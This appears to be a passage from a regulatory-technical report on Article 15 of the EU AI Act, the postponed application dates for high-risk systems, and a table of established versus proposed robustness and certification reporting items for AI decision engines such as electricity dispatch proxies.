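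Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and their instructions must state accuracy levels and metrics. The article lists adversarial inputs as a threat, but it sets no minimum margin and does not require formal proof. A dispatch proxy counts as high-risk if it is a safety component in the electricity supply.

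An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Aviation follows a separate process, for which EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to the section of the Act that contains Article 15.

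### Established practice and proposals

The table separates items with a clear precedent from those proposed here. Most of the proposals need little or no extra computation, because the vendor already has the numbers. Subgroup coverage is harder to report, because an operator may wait years to record enough storms.

| Item | Status | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Property and perturbation set | Established | Required by ISO/IEC |
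| What stays fixed, and whether the input or the world changes | Proposed here | |
| Exact program, arithmetic and tolerances | Partly established | Fixed software in the verifier competition, configuration control at EASA |
| Verifier version and time limit | Established in research | Chen and colleagues |
| Proved, violated and undecided cases | Established | ISO/IEC allows for all three outcomes |
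| Found and proved bounds side by side | Established in optimisation, proposed here for vendors | Chen and colleagues |
| Share certified at each radius | Established for image classifiers, proposed here for decision engines | Research on randomised smoothing |
| Lower tail, and a check that the worst case never shrinks | Proposed here | |
| Sample size, confidence level, distribution and separate calibration data | Established in statistics | Split conformal prediction |
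| Coverage by subgroup | Established method, proposed here as a requirement | Group-wise conformal prediction |
| Numerical trigger for recalibration | Proposed here | EASA asks how operators detect drift |
| Separate entries for proofs and probabilities | Proposed here | |
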